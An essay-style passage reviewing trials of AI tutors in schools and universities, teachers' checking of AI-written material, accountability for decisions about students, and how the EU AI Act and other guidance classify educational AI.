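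The assistant also did little tutoring. By default it gave students the answer. Instructors could choose a mode that guided students towards an answer instead, but only two had it switched on at the end of the semester. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% for feedback on their own work.

Liu and colleagues have used two titles for their study. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* suggests that students received tutoring, while the other refers, more accurately, only to access. The trial is a good reason to doubt that an optional assistant will by itself help a course, but it is weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades.

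### An AI tutor in a teacher's lesson

In a 2026 trial in Sierra Leone, teachers led students in using Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that teaches a subject through questions and explanations. The trial found a gain of 0.258 standard deviations.

The AI assistants in Maryland and Sierra Leone both supplemented human teaching, so neither trial shows whether a machine could replace a teacher. In Sierra Leone, teachers made the AI part of the lesson, whereas students in Maryland were left to find it on a website. The gain in Sierra Leone therefore came from the teacher and the software together. To find out what Gemini contributed, researchers would need to compare these lessons with equally well-organised ones in which teachers used a textbook or another program.

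The result gives some support to Han's view that teachers should direct the work, but less to the claim that AI can't take over a meaningful part of it. If Gemini did the explaining while the teacher kept the class working, it did something most people would call teaching.

### Why the results differ

The trials differ in so many ways that their results don't really contradict each other.

| | Eedi, first trial | Ennion and McLellan | Maryland |
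|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the tasks | The platform, in maths lessons | The researchers | The instructors |
| When students got the AI's help | After a wrong answer | When they chose | If they opened the assistant |
| Did a person check the messages? | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison | Typed chat with a tutor, or a hint | One-to-one teacher, or a search engine | Similar classes without the assistant |
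| Length | Seven weeks of separate short sessions | Two 20-minute rounds | One semester |
| Main measure | First question on the next topic | Questions solved with help, effort and stress | Grades and online activity |
| Result | AI level or slightly ahead | Teacher ahead | Classes with the assistant behind |

The most informative difference between the trials may be who decided when students would work with the AI. On Eedi, help appeared automatically after a mistake, and in Sierra Leone a teacher led the session. At Maryland, students had to seek out the assistant, and about 85% never did. Results were better in the trials where students didn't have to make that decision themselves. Four trials are too few to establish a rule, especially since their students ranged from teenagers to undergraduates, but the pattern fits records showing that students make little use of optional software.

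The effect of the human checking is less clear. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, a summary of research on AI tutoring, reports that adding human oversight improves engagement but not achievement. Eedi's tutors thought they had helped with engagement, by changing the pace so that children didn't give up. But neither Eedi trial included a group with an unsupervised AI, so the trials can't show whether the tutors improved learning or mostly made minor edits, such as deleting emojis.

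The human tutors on Eedi could only type, and had to judge a pupil's mood from a few short messages. This favoured the LLM, which works entirely in text. A teacher who can see a student's face or hear a hesitation has more information, which may help to explain why Ennion and McLellan's students did better with the teacher. It can't be the whole explanation, because the human tutors in Northcutt and colleagues' trial were on video calls and the AI tutors still roughly matched them. The tasks also differed, since Eedi's questions came with ready-made diagnoses, while the sixth-formers were working on unfamiliar problems beyond their course.

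The choice of measure could reverse a ranking. In the Turkish trial, students who got answers from GPT-4 did better during practice and worse on the test. Ennion and McLellan counted questions that students solved with help available, so the teacher's lead in their study might have grown, shrunk or disappeared on a later test. Maryland's final grades cover a much longer period, but they depend on who is grading.

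Only the Maryland trial followed students for a whole semester, and most of its students never used the tool. We can learn little from these trials about how a student's understanding, confidence and effort develop over months with the same teacher, which is what Han cares about most. Researchers could study this by giving some students an unsupervised AI tutor and others a human tutor for a school year, making sure both groups used them, and testing everyone without help some weeks after the year ended.

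All of the systems also used older models, and Google and OpenAI have since released much stronger ones. The first Eedi trial used a version of LearnLM that Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the paper reporting the trial advised researchers to use the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. Maryland's assistant ran on GPT-4o, and Ennion had finished collecting data by August 2025.

Better models should help most where the older ones lacked ability, such as in diagnosing an unusual error or explaining a problem beyond the syllabus. They would probably have made less difference at Maryland, where most students never opened the assistant. On Eedi, LearnLM already made few maths mistakes, so there was little room to improve its accuracy. A newer model might be better at recognising that a child has had enough questions, but it would still need to know how the child was feeling, which a few typed words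 may not show.

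## Dividing the work, and the responsibility, between teachers and AI

Schools are already deciding which jobs to give to AI, without waiting for better trials. Han proposes letting AI draft teaching materials, find course resources, summarise administrative information and prepare routine messages, which teachers then revise. Teachers would keep control of judging students' reasoning, deciding when to intervene, responding to disengagement and settling conflicts.

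A job belongs on the first list if "literal correctness and structural consistency are sufficient". A reminder about Friday's museum trip belongs there because it only has to get the date and place right, but a comment on Owen's 2/7 doesn't, because it can be correct and still be the wrong thing to say to him.

Some tasks are hard to assign to either teachers or AI. The program that drafts the trip reminder could also draft a message telling Farah's parents that she has stopped working in maths, but that message needs most of the judgment that Han wants teachers to keep. Han cites a similar warning from the education researcher Neil Selwyn that work which looks routine enough to automate may affect teaching in ways that appear only in practice.

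### What retrieval adds

Han is most hopeful about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a way of making an LLM answer from chosen documents. A teacher or school picks the documents, such as the syllabus, the assigned readings and the teacher's own notes. When a student asks a question, the program searches them for relevant passages and adds these to the LLM's prompt, and the LLM bases its answer on them. If Owen's class learned fractions with paper strips, the answer can use paper strips too. Anyone who doubts the answer can check the passages.

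Han argues that retrieval makes answers more accurate without improving instructional judgment. A program might find three explanations of common denominators in the teacher's notes, but it would still have to choose one for Owen or decide to let him think. Han's evidence for better accuracy is a review of retrieval-augmented generation in health care, though there is little reason to expect a different result with course documents. Han also cites his own earlier work, which suggests that students who learn well with such tools do so largely by working to make sense of the sources themselves.

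How much retrieval helps with judgment probably depends on what is in the collection. A syllabus contains nothing about Owen. But Eedi's platform looked up the likely misconception behind each wrong answer and passed it to LearnLM, which is close to retrieving a diagnosis. A collection could also hold Owen's last fifty answers and a note from his teacher that he rushes. The LLM would still have to choose what to do, but it would have more of the information a teacher has. Han's claim is plausible for course materials and largely untested for records about students. Eedi's second trial, which compares an AI tutor with and without such records, should help test it.

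### Where the two lists blur

Some software already does jobs on the teachers' list. In Northcutt and colleagues' trial, the AI tutors decided for an hour when to explain and when to ask a question. Automated graders judge reasoning, with mixed results. Twenty years ago, Scooter, the animated dog, was already responding to students who gamed the system. Han says only that these jobs are "better kept" with teachers, so such software would refute the division only if it did the jobs well.

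This can vary within a single conversation. The edits by Eedi's tutors suggest that LearnLM was better at choosing what to ask next than at noticing that a child had had enough. Han lists deciding when to intervene as one job, but it involves both skills.

The list of tasks for AI has exceptions too. In a study led by Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University, seven maths teachers used ChatGPT to write word problems that matched their students' interests. Aniefuna, in *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, reports that it suggested Minecraft, a game made almost entirely of square blocks, for a lesson on radius and diameter. According to EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom*, the teachers repeatedly had to correct its suggestions. A problem about a particular video game worked, but one about video games in general did not.

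This supports Han's point that a draft is only as useful as the teacher's changes make it. But some of what the teachers added was just information about what their students like, which a school could collect with a short survey and give to the program.

Hollis Robbins, an American university administrator, would divide the work quite differently. According to Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship*, Robbins wants AI to deliver all general-education courses at university. AI would present the content, create projects and assess them, and some teachers would stay on as mentors. This would give AI the assessment that Han reserves for teachers. If Han is right about how much teachers learn from assessing work, these mentors would know much less about their students than teachers do now.

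In *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Kotiyal and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 American teachers and found that district policies, professional norms and commitments to students, as well as what the software could do, shaped where they drew such lines for themselves.

### Advice for a human tutor

Tutor CoPilot divides the work of writing a single reply between an LLM and a human tutor. During a typed maths session, the tutor can press a button to have the LLM suggest three replies to the student's mistake, each based on a teaching strategy such as asking a question or giving a hint. The tutor can send one, edit it, ask for another or choose from seven further strategies. The student never sees the tool. Tutor CoPilot uses the three-step model that Stanford researchers drew from experienced teachers' explanations of their decisions.

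Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested Tutor CoPilot in a randomised trial with 783 tutors and more than 1,000 students in a school district in the southern United States. The trial ran from late March to mid-May 2024. The main outcome was whether the student passed a short quiz at the end of the session.

| Tutors | Students passing without Tutor CoPilot | Students passing with it |
|---|---|---|
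| All tutors | 62% | 66% |
| Lower-rated tutors | 56% | 65% |
| Less experienced tutors | 61% | 68% |

These figures count every session in which the tutor could have used the tool. The researchers estimate a gain of 14 percentage points in sessions where tutors did use it. The overall gain of 4 points therefore implies that tutors used it in about three sessions out of ten.

The tool also changed what tutors wrote. Tutors who had it were about 10% more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, while those without it were about 10% more likely to offer generic encouragement. In interviews, tutors said they liked the tool's clear explanations but had to simplify some suggestions that were "too smart" for the child's grade.

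A quiz at the end of a session is a weak test of lasting learning because the student has just had help. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year with the tool might raise standardised test scores by 0.024 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. But the tool costs only about $20 per tutor a year. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4,800 a year for coaching one teacher, though coaching may teach skills that last after it ends.

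Tutor CoPilot's design follows Han's advice exactly, because a person stays in control and AI is a reference. But the results suggest that the AI was more than a reference. Students of lower-rated tutors with the tool did at least as well as students of higher-rated tutors without it, so the software seems to have supplied much of what made the better tutors better at getting students through the quiz. The AI contributed a diagnosis, a strategy and some wording, while the tutor decided when to ask for advice and what to send.

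The tutor's share may still have been essential. A suggestion too advanced for a nine-year-old doesn't help unless somebody notices the problem. To find out how much the tutors added, the researchers would have needed a third group of students who received the AI's first suggestion directly. They would also have needed to take the tool away afterwards to see whether tutors had learned from it or come to depend on it.

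Students with and without the tool gave similar answers about whether their tutor cared how well they did in maths. Their ratings were already high. Students also changed tutors more often than the researchers had planned, so relationships had little chance to develop in either group.

### The cost of checking

Both Han's division and Tutor CoPilot depend on a person checking what the AI writes, and the time spent checking reduces the time the AI saves.

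Suppose a worksheet takes a teacher 30 minutes to write, and requesting one from an AI and reading it carefully takes 10. If the draft is unusable, the teacher still has to write the worksheet, for a total of 40 minutes. When one draft in five is unusable, the average is 16 minutes, a saving of nearly half. When half are unusable, the average is 25 minutes, a saving of only 5. When more than two-thirds are unusable, the teacher would be faster without the AI.

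Teachers' accounts suggest that the checking can be substantial. Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson, in *When the prompting stops*, interviewed 57 teachers at eight schools in Sweden and Australia. The teachers had used generative AI and felt confident with it, but described having to amend, rewrite or replace much of its output. One complained that the AI had no information about the students, the school or the school's rules, so its general lesson plans needed a lot of changes.

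Much of this work involved imagining how a particular class or small group would respond to the material, according to EducationHQ's *Teachers spend ‘ironic’ amount of time re-working AI material*. Teachers relied on what had worked before and on what felt right. The researchers accept that longer and better prompts might fix some of the problems, but writing them also takes time.

The researchers compare these teachers to the shop staff who keep self-checkout machines running. When a shopper can't get an item to scan, an employee steps in, which makes the machine look more automatic than it is. In a follow-up paper, *Fixing teachers' problems?* (Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn, 2026), the same team treats such repair as labour that schools tend to overlook.

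Interviews can show what kind of work teachers do, but not whether AI saves them time overall. A teacher who rewrites half of an AI-generated lesson plan may still finish sooner than one who writes the whole plan. The interviews also predate the current models, which probably need less correction on facts and format. But even a better model lacks information about a particular class unless somebody supplies it.

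Punya Mishra worries most about new teachers. In *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools*, Mishra argues that experts repair AI material because they can see what is wrong with it, while novices may not notice that it needs repair. In the worksheet example, a novice might spend only 10 minutes reading each draft and hand out the fifth that are bad with the rest, and so would appear to save more time than the expert.

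Tutor CoPilot's results seem to contradict this, because less experienced tutors gained from it and lower-rated tutors gained the most. Both findings can be right because the tasks differ. Tutor CoPilot used a method built on experts' reasoning to suggest a sentence or two about one maths mistake. The tutor saw the student's reply straight away, so a weak suggestion would waste a minute. A term's lesson plans involve far more choices, and a teacher may not discover a bad choice for weeks. Novices are probably safer with AI advice that is short and specific, and whose mistakes show up quickly.

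### What automation leaves people to do

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with automating chemical plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator must also watch the machine for rare failures, a task people do badly, and gets less practice at the skills needed to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in human skill. Hendrick's *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation* applies her argument to AI in offices and schools.

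Han's division would leave teachers with similar work. A teacher who no longer writes worksheets or answers routine messages would spend more of the day on confused, upset and withdrawn students. Many teachers would welcome that, since it is why they took the job. But easy work also gives them a rest between hard decisions, and some of it is practice. A teacher writing fractions problems has to think about which wrong answers each one might produce, and she needs the same knowledge to interpret Owen's 2/7.

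The comparison with a chemical plant is imperfect because an operator might go months without taking control, while a teacher who gets worksheets from an AI still teaches every day. The risk of losing practice is greater when AI takes over marking or conversation with students, and greatest for people who never had the skill. Doucet similarly argues that the time saved when AI drafts a lesson plan may be the thinking time that builds a teacher's judgment.

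Watching for failures is a more immediate difficulty. Hendrick cites research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. People miss errors the machine doesn't flag and follow its wrong advice, and experience and training alone don't prevent this. Boston Consulting Group surveyed nearly 1,500 workers in various industries. Those who had to monitor AI closely reported 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload than those who didn't, but those who used AI to get rid of repetitive tasks reported less burnout. A teacher who is alerted that eleven students have understood the lesson and four haven't, as in the earlier example of flawed reasoning, might experience this more as monitoring than as relief.

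Bainbridge's argument doesn't settle whether to automate. Suppose a tutor checks 1,000 AI messages, a quarter of them faulty. The tutor stays alert and catches 90% of the faults, so 25 faulty messages reach students. A better model then produces faults in only 1% of messages. The tutor now almost never finds a fault, so catches just half of them, but only 5 faulty messages reach students.

The tutor has become much worse at checking, but students see far fewer faulty messages. The school is also paying somebody to read 1,000 messages to stop 5, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what is in those 5. Stopping five clumsy hints would hardly justify the expense, but stopping a cheerful reply to a child who had hinted at trouble at home might. A sensible school would probably stop checking every message at that point and have people look closely at the few kinds of conversation where a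 mistake could do serious harm.

### Who answers for a decision

Some critics of automation also argue on moral grounds that certain decisions about a student need a person who can answer for them, even if a machine would decide more accurately.

Suppose an LLM recommends that Owen join the lower maths group, and his mother asks why. A teacher who made the decision can give reasons, listen to what Owen's mother knows, admit a mistake and change the decision. An LLM can produce reasons and even an apology, but it has nothing at stake if the decision turns out badly, and no ongoing commitment to Owen or his family.

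Doucet (2026), in *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education*, calls the danger an "accountability vacuum". Armand Doucet, a Canadian teacher and vice-principal, wrote the report for Education International, the world federation of education unions. His example is England's exam regulator, Ofqual, which used an algorithm in 2020 to adjust teacher-assessed A-level grades. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of them, and poorer students were more likely to lose out. Doucet says legal and moral responsibility for the harm nevertheless remained diffuse.

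In this example, people designed the algorithm, approved it and published its results, but their involvement did not ensure that anyone answered for the harm. People can also be accountable for decisions they don't make themselves. A teacher can answer for a textbook she didn't write, and a school can answer for software it chose. Most people would be content to let a program choose Owen's next practice problem if somebody at the school would deal with complaints about it.

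The moral claim is strongest for decisions with lasting effects, such as grades, ability groups and discipline. A teacher who approves thirty AI-written grades in five minutes is responsible for them only in name, because she can't explain any of them. To answer for Owen's placement, his teacher needs to have seen his work, understand why the program recommended the lower group, and have the time and authority to overrule it. Han similarly wants policy to treat AI as support, not as an "evaluative authority", and to make humans clearly responsible for decisions that use it.

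If this is right, someone must still answer for the decision even as AI improves, but better AI can change what that person should do. A teacher who overruled a much more accurate program on a hunch would also owe Owen's mother an explanation.

### Being noticed by a person

Another moral argument concerns attention. Writing for Education International, Mishra recalls that Mrs. Sehgal, his fourth-grade science teacher in New Delhi, noticed his interest in science and told his mother about it. He says this changed how he saw himself and influenced his later choices.

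A program could easily detect that a child asks many questions about science and send a message home, but the message may not mean the same thing as one from a teacher. A teacher with a full class can't pay close attention to everyone, so when she singles out one child, the child learns that someone who has known many children saw something unusual. A child wouldn't learn this from a program that sends encouraging messages to every family, but might from a more selective one.

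That is an argument about effects, and researchers could test it by sending families similar messages, some written by a person and some by software, and telling them truthfully which kind they had received. Such a test might miss part of what Mishra valued in Mrs. Sehgal's remark. Suppose his mother had discovered years later that software wrote it and sent it to every parent. The remark would already have encouraged him, but he would probably feel that he had lost something. If so, part of what he valued was that a particular person had cared enough to say it.

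Doucet goes further and says that teaching depends on trust and connection, which no system can provide. He quotes Ben Gomes, who leads Google's work on learning, as saying he knew nobody whose potential a book alone had unlocked. Stories like these come mostly from people whom a teacher noticed, and many students go through school without a teacher like Mrs. Sehgal. Doucet also says neuroscience has confirmed that relationships are part of how learning works, citing research on how people's brain activity aligns when they interact. Such alignment doesn't by itself show that the relationship caused the learning.

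Some young people may not share the preference for a person. Doucet cites a 2024 survey in which 41% of Americans aged 14 to 22 believed AI would understand their feelings better than a human. That may have as much to do with how well adults listen to them as with AI, but it suggests that a school can't assume students will feel cared for just because a person is in charge.

Neither argument rules out using software to help a teacher pay attention. If a program alerts a teacher that Farah has written nothing since Tuesday, and the teacher goes over to talk to her, a person has still noticed her. The value of that attention would disappear if the program also wrote the teacher's side of the conversation.

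Education International represents teachers' unions, so it has an interest in having people keep doing this work. That interest is a reason to check its factual claims carefully, but it doesn't affect whether Owen's mother deserves an answer.

### When no teacher is available

All these arguments are comparisons between a machine and a teacher, but many students don't have that choice. Doucet cites a UNESCO projection that the world will be short of nearly 44 million primary and secondary teachers by 2030, mostly in school systems that are already stretched. Refusing an AI tutor doesn't give a child in a class of seventy, or one with no trained teacher, a teacher like Mrs. Sehgal. Even well-staffed schools have nobody available when a student gets stuck on homework at nine in the evening.

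Hendrick makes a similar case within richer countries, where disadvantaged students are more likely to have inexperienced teachers and schools where staff leave often. He doesn't think AI can reproduce the best teachers, but it might improve lessons and assessment where they are worst. On this view, an AI tutor should be compared with whatever the student would otherwise have.

This is a strong argument against banning AI from the jobs on Han's second list, but it doesn't refute the claim that students are owed a person's attention. A government can owe children teachers and still be right to give them software in the meantime. The danger is that it then uses the software as a reason to stop hiring teachers. A ministry that says the choice is "AI or nothing" may be able to reduce its shortage by paying teachers more.

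The schools with the fewest teachers also have the fewest people to check the AI. Doucet expects underfunded schools to accumulate poor AI-written lessons fastest and to question them least. In the American reading trials, the children who worked alone used the software very little, particularly the weaker readers. A school that had an AI tutor but no teachers would have both problems.

The results for Tutor CoPilot suggest that where some staff are available, supporting them with AI is better than giving children a machine alone or nothing. A school short of experienced teachers may still be able to find less experienced people and give them this support at a small cost per person. The children then have somebody who expects them to turn up, and the AI can help with the parts of teaching that the adult doesn't yet know how to do.

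### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text, which lists four uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course
- evaluating what students have learned
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- monitoring students for cheating in tests

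High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must manage the risks and design the systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them, which is close to what Owen's mother was asking for.

These rules will not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. One reason was that the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The ban on inferring students' emotions from their faces or voices already applies.

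The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026, and its *Education and vocational training* page gives examples. They set the boundary differently from Han.

| Use of AI | Under Han's division | In the Commission's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing grades that count towards a final result | Teacher keeps control | High-risk |
| Writing progress reports that a teacher uses when setting final grades | Teacher keeps control of the evaluation | High-risk |
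| Adjusting pace and materials to keep a neurodivergent student engaged | Teacher keeps control | Not high-risk if it doesn't assess learning or determine grades |
| Checking a teacher's exam for unclear wording | AI may help | Exempt |

Han sorts jobs by how much interpretation they need, while the Commission's examples depend mostly on whether the result affects a student's grades or opportunities. Responding to disengagement takes a lot of interpretation, but a mistake rarely affects a student for years. A mistake in a final grade might, even when the marking is simple. The law is therefore closer to the argument about accountability than to the one about what machines can do.

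The law's treatment of an ordinary AI tutor is less clear. The Act covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when those outcomes are used to "steer the learning process". Read literally, that could include a program that estimates whether Owen has mastered common denominators and picks his next problem. But the Commission puts several feedback-only tools outside the high-risk category. The Act also exempts some systems that do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, unless they profile individuals, as many tutoring systems arguably do. A developer would want a clearer answer before December 2027.

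UNESCO, the UN's education agency, can't impose rules like these, but its guidance influences governments. Doucet reports that UNESCO described education as a public good and a common endeavour in 2021, and warned in 2023 that claims about AI's potential went beyond the evidence. These principles support caution but don't cover which jobs a school may delegate to AI.

Scotland's 2026 guidance, which the government wrote with the country's largest teaching union, is more specific. Doucet says the guidance requires AI to support human teaching and forbids AI from making decisions on behalf of teachers or schools. Taken literally, this ban would stop an AI tutor from choosing Owen's next fractions problem. If the ban covers only decisions that a school might have to justify to a parent, the tutor could choose the problem, but Owen's teacher would still decide which maths group he joins.
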